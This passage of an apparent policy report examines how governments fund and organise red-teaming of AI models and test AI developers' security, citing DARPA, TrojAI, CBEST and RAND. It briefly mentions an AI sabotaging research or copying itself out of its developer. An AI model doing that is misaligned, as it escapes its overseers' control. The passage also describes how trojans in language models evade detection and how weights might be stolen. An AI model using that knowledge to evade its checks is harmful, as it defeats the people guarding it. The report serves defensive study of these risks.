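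The decision to have the Treasury lead is harder to defend. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for years. CISA had the central role in warning about flaws until the administration cut it back. The order gave it a supporting role, as Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had anticipated from a draft.

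Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, doubts that the CERT Coordination Center has enough analysts. Glasswing alone produced nearly 12,000 new findings in about two months. If one person could check ten a day, keeping up would take nearly 30 full-time analysts. With fewer, reports could wait for weeks or months, and a large store of unpatched flaws in one place would be a tempting target for hackers.

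Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that no central office can set a single sequence for installing patches that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A hospital may not be able to switch off a scanner for an update until its patients have gone home. It can still use a national list to see which flaws criminals are using.

Companies may hesitate to take part for legal reasons too. A 2015 law protects them from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (the law firm Wiley Rein, 2026) advised companies to look into other protections, such as contracts, in case Congress did not renew the law in time.

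There is no public evidence yet that Gold Eagle works. At the launch the White House said it had already begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no numbers. In September CISA began moving to VINCE-NT, a more automated reporting platform, which may help with the volume of reports (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). But by early December the government did not appear to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse had handled or how many patches had followed.

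Gold Eagle is less than five months old and much of its work has to stay secret, so the missing figures do not prove that it has failed. But Moussouris warned at the start that nobody would know whether it helped unless the government first measured how quickly organisations were fixing flaws without it. If utilities had taken 40 days to install an urgent patch before July and took 15 days now, that would be good evidence that it had helped. Glasswing has plenty of reports, so a large number of them would not be good evidence.

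### Who gets a model early

Organisations that want to search their own systems for flaws need access to the model as well as other people's reports. The June order offers early access to trusted partners, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

A place on the list can be valuable because a security company with a month's head start could offer customers protection that its rivals could not. Developers may want places too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that developers who stay out of the voluntary scheme may be at a disadvantage in becoming trusted partners and winning government contracts. Without criteria, a rejected company cannot know whether officials thought its security was weak, saw no need for it to have the model, or turned it down for personal reasons.

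In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This seems sensible. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but a rural hospital with two computer technicians could do little with a model that finds flaws, because it cannot rewrite the software it buys. The software's maker can, and one patch would protect every hospital that installed it. Criteria based on function could put that maker ahead of a larger or better-connected company that maintains nothing important.

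Officials have some reason to want discretion in choosing partners. They may need to add one overnight when a new model finds a flaw in an obscure but vital product, but an emergency exception would allow for that. A foreign intelligence service could also design a front company to fit published criteria. That is a reason to investigate applicants, which the government would have to do anyway. It could also publish the criteria without naming the partners.

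Anthropic faces a similar choice with its own programme. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing and a separate verification programme into three tiers of access. Wider access lets more defenders look for flaws, but each new organisation adds a place where access to the model could be stolen or misused. A company can settle that trade-off largely as it likes, but officials who help decide which private firms get a head start owe the firms left out a better explanation than a company would.

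## Public money for outside testers

Government testing offices are small, so governments also pay university laboratories, defence contractors and security companies to attack AI systems or build tools for doing so. They can fund a research programme, offer a prize, hire a contractor or award a grant. Each method gives testers different incentives and carries different risks of poor work.

| Method | Who sets the target | Who owns the findings | What the money pays for | What tends to go wrong |
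|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | The agency, often years ahead | Usually the research teams, with rights of use for the government | Staff and equipment, whatever the result | Teams tune their methods to the agency's test |
| Prize or open competition | The organisers | The competitors, unless the rules require release | Results that beat those of rivals | Competitors chase whatever the scoring counts |
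| Service contract | The buyer, in a specification | Usually the buyer | Agreed deliverables | The supplier meets the specification and stops there |
| Grant | The researcher, within a theme | Usually the researcher | The proposed work | Research drifts from what testers need towards what academics like to publish |

### Research programmes

In February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, asked for defences against *deception attacks*, which alter an AI system's inputs to cause errors. A sticker on a tank, for instance, might make an image classifier label the tank a school bus. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) barred organisations funded to build defences from also building the system for testing them, and assigned the design of test scenarios to a separate government evaluator.

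DARPA scored each defence by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered. Let *N* be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The score is

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*).

A second score, (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*), compares the new defence with an existing one, where *B* is the accuracy under attack with the existing defence. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The existing defence raises that 10% to 38%, and the new one raises it to 66%. The new defence recovers 56 of the 80 lost points, so the first score is 0.7. The existing defence recovers 28, so the second score is 2. Those scores were roughly DARPA's goals for images in the second of three phases.

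By the end of the programme, DARPA wanted a recovery score above 0.95 and, for sound and video, more than 100 times the improvement that existing defences gave. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so however good the new defences were, they could meet the second goal only where existing ones recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy.

GARD produced tools that other people could use. One was Armory, a testbed where researchers can test a defence against known attacks under varying conditions (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and released others as open source. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the defences state-of-the-art, but there is little public evidence for that beyond his statement. The Pentagon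 had requested $10 million for GARD in its last year.

The design's main weakness was that DARPA tested defences only against published attacks and barred the teams from inventing new ones. CAISI's hijacking study showed that a system that resists published attacks may still fail against new ones.

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to look for *trojans*, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model. A model with a trojan works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a pattern in a picture, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. This is a practical problem for any agency that downloads or buys a model, because it usually can't check how the supplier trained it.

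*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators in TrojAI acted as the attacker, training 19,264 models and putting trojans in about half. Research teams practised on some of these models, then sent their detection software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models on machines with no internet connection and published the scores. Sending the hidden models to the teams would have been easier, but IARPA wanted software that worked without human help, and people could have used the models to find the answers by hand.

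Two kinds of detector did best. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other reconstructs the trigger, which takes far more computing. Both gave false alarms, partly because clean models pick up accidental shortcuts that look like trojans. One clean image classifier, for example, performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between eight and nine in the morning.

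The teams also tuned their detectors to each round of tests. In one round on large language models, which had only 12 test models, four teams' detectors separated the clean models from the trojaned ones perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on trojans that worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. An attacker may therefore be harder to catch if their trojan works only some of the time.

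Reese and colleagues say that removing a trojan without damaging the model remains unsolved, and they call large language models a "security crisis". This result is disappointing after more than five years, but it is useful, and a company selling trojan detectors would have had little reason to publish it. The programme also looks dated. IARPA planned TrojAI in 2019, when image classifiers were the obvious target, and the largest models it tested had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

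DARPA's newer programme, SABER, pays for a red team to attack self-driving vehicles and drones in conditions close to those of a battlefield. The earlier GARD programme excluded military systems and ordinary cybersecurity. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

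DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan. After four months of preparation, the testers spend nine months running exercises on ground vehicles, then repeat them with drones. Early exercises provide a baseline for the red and blue teams' performance, so that DARPA can tell whether new tools help.

DARPA is merging the organisations it selects into a single red team and will vary how much that team knows about its target, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Varying the information is a good idea because it should show how much the testers' access affects what they find. Merging the organisations is riskier because companies that otherwise compete for Pentagon work may be slow to show each other their best attacks.

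The known awards are modest. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware's work could run into 2028, and there don't seem to be any public results yet.

### Prizes and open competitions

A competition can bring in people who would never answer a Pentagon call for proposals. In August 2023, with White House support, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from eight developers. Each had up to 50 minutes to collect points by, for example, getting a model to state something false or give away a hidden credit card number. The event produced more than 17,000 conversations and a lot of publicity. It could find few flaws that take longer than 50 minutes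 to expose, and a points system rewards repeating an easy trick over spending the whole session on a hard one.

The Pentagon later tried a smaller group of testers with more relevant knowledge. In a pilot whose results it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses, including biases. A nurse may notice a plausible but dangerous dose that a professional hacker would miss. However, a report is not a confirmed flaw, and the number of reports is a poor guide to how many patients a chatbot would have harmed.

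DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used AI to attack and repair ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic study of the contest, calls it the largest yet for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems also found some that nobody had planted.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
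| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | 0 | 11 |

The semifinal counts of planted flaws come from DARPA (2024). For the final, DARPA announced that the teams had found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those they found. The second figure must be a mistake, because the teams found 54 flaws and patched 43 of them, which is 80%. The 86% and 68% both fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the health research agency involved in the contest. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead lists 70 known flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. The improvement over the semifinal is large either way, though the two rounds used different software.

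DARPA also put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, and compared this with the hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. This comparison makes the automated systems look cheaper than they were. Seven teams were searching the same programs, so more than one could succeed on the same flaw, and finding and patching it could each count as a success. The $152 covers computing and the use of AI models, which cost about $359,000 for the whole final, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different planted flaws. That is still cheap for finding a serious flaw, but it excludes the cost of the engineers who spent two years building the systems.

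The prizes helped to pay for those engineers. DARPA put the total at more than $29 million, including $8.5 million for the top three teams in the final. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, and that all seven finalists agreed to release their tools as open source. DARPA had made release a condition of accepting a semifinal prize and competing in the final. This was probably the best decision in the contest, because otherwise the public would have paid for seven private products that small software projects could not use without a licence.

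Another weakness of prizes is that a team can win by finding flaws nobody ever fixes. To address this, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million after the final to work on important open-source software, and it tracked how they dealt with the software's maintainers. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the full sum, each flaw cost about $17,000. Project Glasswing produced far more findings, in the tens of thousands, but maintainers can't keep up with them. DARPA's limit per project discourages teams from overwhelming a single volunteer with reports.

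The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a hackathon at which American academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws. The plan named several agencies to coordinate the work, including the Pentagon and CAISI, but set no date, budget or prizes. It isn't clear whether the hackathon has taken place.

NIST has got further with a different kind of open test, the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which invites volunteers to have their models tested on data the models have never seen. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST (2026) published a road map on 24 July, and testing was due to start in August. So far the programme's clearest products are its plans and the testing system. AITE isn't red-teaming, because nobody attacks the models, so a model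 could come top in genomics and still follow any malicious instruction hidden in an image.

### Contracts and partnerships

A government that knows exactly what it needs can buy it. In 2025 the European AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing general-purpose models. It divided the work into six lots. Five cover types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
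- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The sixth lot covers software for testing AI agents. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, enough to fund a small specialist team but not a laboratory trial with hundreds of volunteers.

A contract suits a regulator such as the Commission, which can require confidentiality and specify tests that would withstand a developer's challenge. But somebody has to write the specification before the work starts. Suppose it calls for 500 questions on hacking, and a year later the worrying models are agents that break into networks by themselves. The contractor could fulfil the contract with 500 excellent questions that are of little use to the regulator. The Commission can reduce this risk by paying for a team's time and deciding the tasks as it goes, but it then needs staff who know enough to direct the team.

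In the United States, CAISI has obtained outside help through a cooperative research agreement rather than an ordinary purchase. Since February 2025 it has worked this way with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses. US law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and knowledge to such an agreement, but not money, which suits CAISI's small budget.

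The first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that experts prepared 600 questions. These are realistic questions whose answers could serve a good purpose or a bad one, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas older tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

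Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. They typically answered around half correctly, and the best managed about 67%. On a test of this length, chance would move a score by only about four percentage points either way, so the best models really are better at this chemistry. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

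Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but it can't measure that from correct answers without a controlled trial. Still, the questions are new and Scale has kept them private, so developers can't easily train their models to pass.

Scale supplied the first test without a fee, but it gains access to government expertise and can tell other customers that it built an official test. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, said Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Even if it acts in good faith, the company has a strong incentive to conclude that the government needs many more tests. CAISI should also make sure that it can keep using the questions if the partnership ends, since it would otherwise have to start again or pay whatever Scale asked.

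### Grants

Grants give researchers more choice. UK AISI's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called a meaningful addition to the field. The total was £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

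The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, had outside experts review the full proposals, and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average would be £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects, but UK AISI has described that sum both as the funding available and as the amount awarded, which may differ.

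Few of the projects it has highlighted involve attacking AI systems. One group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and two Stanford physicists are trying to make training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. This research may prove more valuable than finding another hundred jailbreaks, but funding it will give a government few additional red-teamers in the short term.

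The funding is also irregular. In February UK AISI promised a second round for the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A laboratory that hired a researcher in the spring, hoping for a summer grant, would have had to pay the salary from other funds.

Two smaller funds are closer to the institute's security work. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, open since March 2025, which offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The fund normally pays recipients monthly, after they have done the work, and only if they report on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers, but it favours a large university over a three-person non-profit that can't pay salaries while it waits.

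The other fund supports 20 projects on how AI could disrupt hospitals, energy grids and other systems that society depends on. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) gives a total of about £4 million and a maximum of £200,000 per project. If both figures are right, nearly every project received the maximum.

### Does public money replace the developers' own?

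Supporters of public funding argue that it brings in testers whom developers would never hire, and there is some evidence for this. The Pentagon's clinicians were not professional red-teamers, and TrojAI paid universities to work for years on a problem with no obvious customer. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that researchers lacked money more than interest, but they don't show how many applicants were new to the field. If a professor who already studies AI safety moves from a charity's grant to a government one, the pool of testers has not grown. UK AISI could ask its 60 grant holders what they would have worked on without the funding.

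The opposing worry is that taxpayers are paying for testing that developers ought to fund. A drug company pays for the trials of its own drugs, and a company selling a chatbot can reasonably be expected to pay people to attack it. On that view, DEF CON looks like a bad deal for the public, since about 2,200 visitors tested the chatbots for free, for up to 50 minutes each, and the developers benefited.

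The worry is much weaker where no company could reasonably be billed. Thousands of businesses use the same open-source software, and none of them has enough at stake to pay for securing all of it. Nor can an agency charge an unknown attacker for the cost of finding a trojan. The AI Cyber Challenge and TrojAI are both such cases, and both released their tools or data to the public. A test that several governments can use on every developer's models, which DualChem might become, also seems a fair use of public money, because a developer that paid for it would want to see the questions.

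The Alignment Project is harder to classify. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also among the funders, so developers are helping to pay for research they don't fully control. But these companies also stand to gain more than almost anyone if the research works, because they could not safely sell much more powerful systems without it and will get the published results for free. A larger share from the developers would be fair, though it would also make researchers more dependent on the companies whose products they may have to criticise.

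The Challenge Fund requires applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen, which is the most sensible rule on this, at least on paper. Officials could apply it to every scheme by asking the developers concerned whether they already do the work or plan to, and refusing to pay if they do. For routine tests of a single company's new model, a government could charge the company and choose the testers itself, much as drug regulators charge for reviewing a new medicine.

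## Testing the developers' own security

The safety of a closed model depends partly on how well its developer guards the weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Governments have tested developers' security far less than they have tested the models, at least in public. Regulators have arranged mock attacks on banks and nuclear plants for years, and their experience is probably the best guide to how similar tests of AI developers could work.

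### What an attacker would want

The weights are the most obvious target because they hold the result of nearly all a developer's spending on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, gave estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with $1,000 could generate at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. The figures are old, but running a stolen model is still far cheaper than training one.

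The size of the weights helps the defenders, because a leading model fills terabytes of storage. If a model takes up two terabytes and the company's hardware limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, copying the model over that connection would take about 23 days. A red team could test the limit by trying to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size. It would also have to check whether somebody could carry a disk out of the building.

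Training methods are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that an employee can pass on some of them in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge. It mainly recommends dividing this knowledge so that few people know a complete method, which would hinder work in a laboratory where researchers learn from each other's results.

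An intruder might prefer to tamper with a model, for example by altering its training data to plant a trojan before banks and ministries use it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which developers' security staff helped to shape, also warns that a company's own AI might sabotage research or copy itself out. It treats this as a kind of insider threat, and many of the defences against spies would also help against it.

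Attackers can gain some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In *distillation*, a rival collects the model's answers through ordinary accounts and trains its own model on them. This produces an imitation rather than a copy, but securing the data centre would not prevent it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and found that attackers had already used most of them. They then defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

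| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Testing that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuing attacks by an elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Attempts to steal the weights, by people who know how intelligence agencies work |
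| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for flaws that nobody else has found |

RAND did not intend the levels as a checklist that would guarantee a company's security once completed. A gap in one area can undo good work elsewhere. For example, strong encryption does little good if a forgotten copy of the weights is on a poorly protected server. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

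The experts mostly agreed on the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. They also disagreed about whether a company had to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

Mock attacks could help settle such arguments, but only up to a point. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at level 5 as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. CAISSI's annual budget is a hundredth of that. If a government red team with a few million dollars failed to reach the weights, that would be reasonable evidence that criminals would fail too, but rather weak evidence that a determined foreign intelligence service would.

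### Where the developers stand

Leading developers do not seem to publish independent ratings of their security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, gives the clearest public estimate and places them at roughly level 3. If that is right, they could stop most criminals but not the states with the strongest reasons to steal a model.

The other public evidence is mixed. According to the same commentary, Anthropic has described two measures that approach level 4: a rule that only approved programs may run, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. But in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become rarer. RAND's level 2 does not allow weights to be kept on researchers' laptops.

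Anthropic also had several lapses in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, and the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its product Claude Code. In April a group of outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. None of these reports involves stolen weights. But RAND expects a level 3 company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, so the April intrusion is some evidence that Anthropic had not fully reached that level.

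Companies promise to protect their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies of 12 companies, lists the security of model weights as one of the shared components. These promises provide assurance only once someone outside the company can check them.

### How the Bank of England tests a bank

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. In a test, hired attackers try to break into a financial institution's live systems while most of its staff, including those who watch for intruders, know nothing about it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participating institutions, explains that a regulator can request a test as part of its normal supervision or after an incident. An institution can also ask for one.

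Suppose the regulator chooses a bank that processes card payments. The bank forms a small control group of senior people, usually with only one expert for each system under test. They are the only employees who may know about the test, and the regulator must approve anyone they want to add. The Bank of England recommends a code name unrelated to the bank's name. The regulator and the control group then agree on the services and systems to attack and what the attackers should try to achieve, such as changing payment records.

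The bank hires two kinds of specialist from an approved list. A threat intelligence company spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank, what they want and what they could learn about the bank from outside. It then uses these findings to write realistic attack scenarios, which should consider dishonest employees and compromised suppliers. If the company finds a serious weakness, the bank can fix it at once, and the testers can later act as if it were still there.

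A second company turns the scenarios into a plan and carries it out over about 14 weeks. The control group can halt the attack if it threatens to do damage. In especially destructive scenarios, the attackers may stop once they are able to cause the damage. Afterwards they report what they achieved and assess how well the defenders detected and responded to the attack. The bank writes a repair plan, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

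The planned phases add up to 34 weeks, but a test takes 9 to 12 months on average, depending partly on how quickly the bank can hire its testers. The attackers also need proper permission before they start, because breaking into a computer without it is a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

The bank pays its testers, so both have some reason to want a good result. CBEST therefore requires each to report the other for cheating. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left out a weak system, warned its defenders or pressed for a more favourable report. If testers manipulate the process, the bank must report them to CREST, the industry body that accredits them. The arrangement seems sensible, but it requires testing companies to report the clients who pay them.

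The tests do find weaknesses. Professional Security quoted a commentator who counted 469 successful tactics in 13 tests, or about 36 per test, but also called the tests "limited point in time assessments". American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reported that the 2025 analysis of CBEST results still found institutions often failing to configure their systems securely. That is disappointing after 11 years, but it does not prove that the scheme has failed, because attackers have improved too and nobody knows how the same institutions would have done without it.

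### Europe's threat-led tests

The EU built a similar test into its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. National or European authorities select important financial institutions, which must normally undergo *threat-led penetration testing* at least once every three years. As in CBEST, the attackers work from intelligence about real threats and target live systems, and only a small control team inside the institution knows about the test. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, long enough for the attackers to move slowly and avoid setting off alarms.

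The largest banks must use outside attackers. Other institutions may use their own staff for some tests but must bring in outsiders at least every third time. The intelligence must always come from an outside company.

After the attack, the attackers and defenders review it together. The attackers might show when they copied a password file, and the defenders might find that an alarm went off but sent its warning to a mailbox nobody read. They can then try variations of the attack to see whether other alarms would have worked. This joint work is called *purple teaming*, after the mixture of red and blue, and the defenders probably learn most from it. The defenders must also write their own report on the attack, and the institution must write a repair plan.

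Finally, the authority issues a certificate, which lets regulators in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. The certificate confirms only that the institution carried out the test properly. A bank can still receive one if the attackers reached all their targets, so customers should not treat it as evidence of good security. An equivalent certificate for an AI developer would need to make this clear.

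### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests whether armed guards could keep attackers away from a reactor. In its *force-on-force* inspections, a mock attack team with laser weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor's core. Inspectors study the plant's defences beforehand and choose the targets. If the inspectors find a serious weakness, the plant must add protection before they leave.

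The guards know about an exercise in advance, because they are armed and might otherwise shoot the mock attackers. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise. The exercise can therefore test how well the guards fight, but it is weaker evidence of how alert they are on an ordinary night. A team staging a break-in at an AI data centre with armed guards would also have to warn them, although it could still test the computer defences in secret.

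In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants. Its attackers would often be testing its own guards, and the company could lose a contract if the attackers won convincingly. The NRC answered that its own staff designed and judged the exercises and that Wackenhut was required to keep the attack team separate from the guards.

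Critics could cite a recent case at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee where Wackenhut provided security. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards there had seen the plans for a mock attack before it took place the previous summer, and had then done better than computer simulations predicted. Y-12 belonged to the Energy Department, which ran its own tests, so the case was not evidence of cheating in the NRC's inspections, but it showed how easily a leak can make a test result worthless.

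In 2005 Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold security exercises at each nuclear plant at least every three years and to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence them. It did not forbid companies that guard plants from also supplying the mock attackers. A ban would have been safer, but few companies had enough people with the right training. AI security has a similar shortage of trained people.

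### What would carry over to AI developers

Government attackers, such as a team from the NSA, would know how hostile states operate. RAND expects testers to have that experience from level 4 upwards. Developers might still hesitate to let the NSA into their networks, because its work includes breaking into networks and it may soon help to regulate them. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the agency was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and to require that it see important findings in AI code-breaking first. A company that feared such rules would want a firm promise that testers would not pass on any research they saw.

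Private testers would be easier to accept, but the Wackenhut affair suggests that a company that sells security software to a developer should not also lead the test attack on that developer. Testers' use of AI creates another conflict. A red team that used Claude through an ordinary account to attack Anthropic would send its plans through systems that Anthropic monitors, and might alert the defenders. If it used a rival's model, the rival might learn where Anthropic was weak. An open model run on the team's own computers would avoid both problems but would be weaker, trailing by about four to seven months in cyber ability if UK AISI's estimate for the leading Chinese models is right.

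The legal protection would have to extend beyond the developer's own systems. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, and breaking into someone's computer without authorisation is a crime in both the United States and Britain. A developer can consent to an attack on its own accounts, but probably not to one on a cloud company's equipment or another customer's data. The contract would therefore need the cloud company's written permission and clear limits. It should also require testers to stop once they could copy the real weights and to take a dummy file instead, because a copy made during the test could itself be stolen.

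Testing every three years, as is normal for European banks and American reactors, would be too infrequent. OpenAI released two generations of models within 75 days in 2026, and a test as long as CBEST could begin with one leading model and end several models later. But a company's buildings, staff and suppliers change more slowly, so one full test a year seems a reasonable starting point, with smaller tests when the company opens a data centre or changes its cloud provider.

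In Britain, banks remove personal information and unnecessary technical details, such as the names of systems, from the reports before sending them to the regulator. The regulators also publish the common lessons each year for the rest of the industry (Bank of England, 2024). Removing names hides a bank well enough among dozens of similar ones, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which company had a security weakness. An AI scheme might have to delay publishing its lessons until the repairs were complete, but it could still publish the date of each test and the level of attacker that the testers imitated.

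CBEST and DORA also rely on regulators that can insist on a test and supervise the repairs. The British and American AI testing offices have no such power over a developer's security, so a company could end a voluntary test as soon as it went badly.

### What governments have proposed and what they have done

The White House memorandum of June 2026 comes closest to a government programme for attacking developers with their permission. It gave the agencies involved 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing developers. Distillation is the only threat named in this instruction.

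Besides joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff, the partnerships may include better physical and computer security for data centres, joint research that companies could not do alone, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. All of these are optional. An agency that sent a company a monthly warning about foreign hackers could reasonably claim to have followed the instruction. The published text does not specify how often exercises should be held, who should receive the results or whether a company must fix the weaknesses the red team finds. The work is also subject to available funding.

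Government help may matter most for vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff checks, the strictest of which includes interviews with employees and their references. They are unsure whether a private company can check people well enough to stop a major intelligence service from placing or recruiting someone. A government can draw on intelligence files that a company cannot see. But government vetting would give the state some influence over whom a private company employs, and a researcher who failed a secret check might have no way to challenge it.

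Their draft is a plan for building defences and does not set up a government red team. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. At that level, a company would develop and train its most dangerous models on a network not connected to the internet. The work has to start years ahead because companies cannot quickly add the necessary features to buildings and chips. *Closing the AI Security Gap* has a nearer goal of at least level 4 protection for companies' riskiest internal models, with technical and financial support from the US government.

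Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading developers. An audit can find that a company never cancelled former employees' passwords, but a mock attack is more likely to find that the receptionist lets in anyone posing as a tradesperson. A good scheme would therefore use both.

Much less is known about what governments have done. In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies on their defence. The statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), did not mention any mock attacks. No government appears to have announced that its red team tried to steal a leading developer's model weights.

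Such exercises may have taken place in secret. Officials would have good reason to hide a weakness that a company had not yet fixed, but they have less reason to hide whether the exercises exist. Britain's financial regulators publish their rules and yearly lessons without revealing how to attack a particular bank. The American agencies could at least publish how many developers they have tested and how many have fixed the weaknesses found.

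## Who sees the results and what they change

Testers can share a finding with the developer alone, with a few officials or with the public. In 2026 the US government restricted what its civilian testers could publish, while the British institute kept publishing named models' scores.

### Who could use a finding

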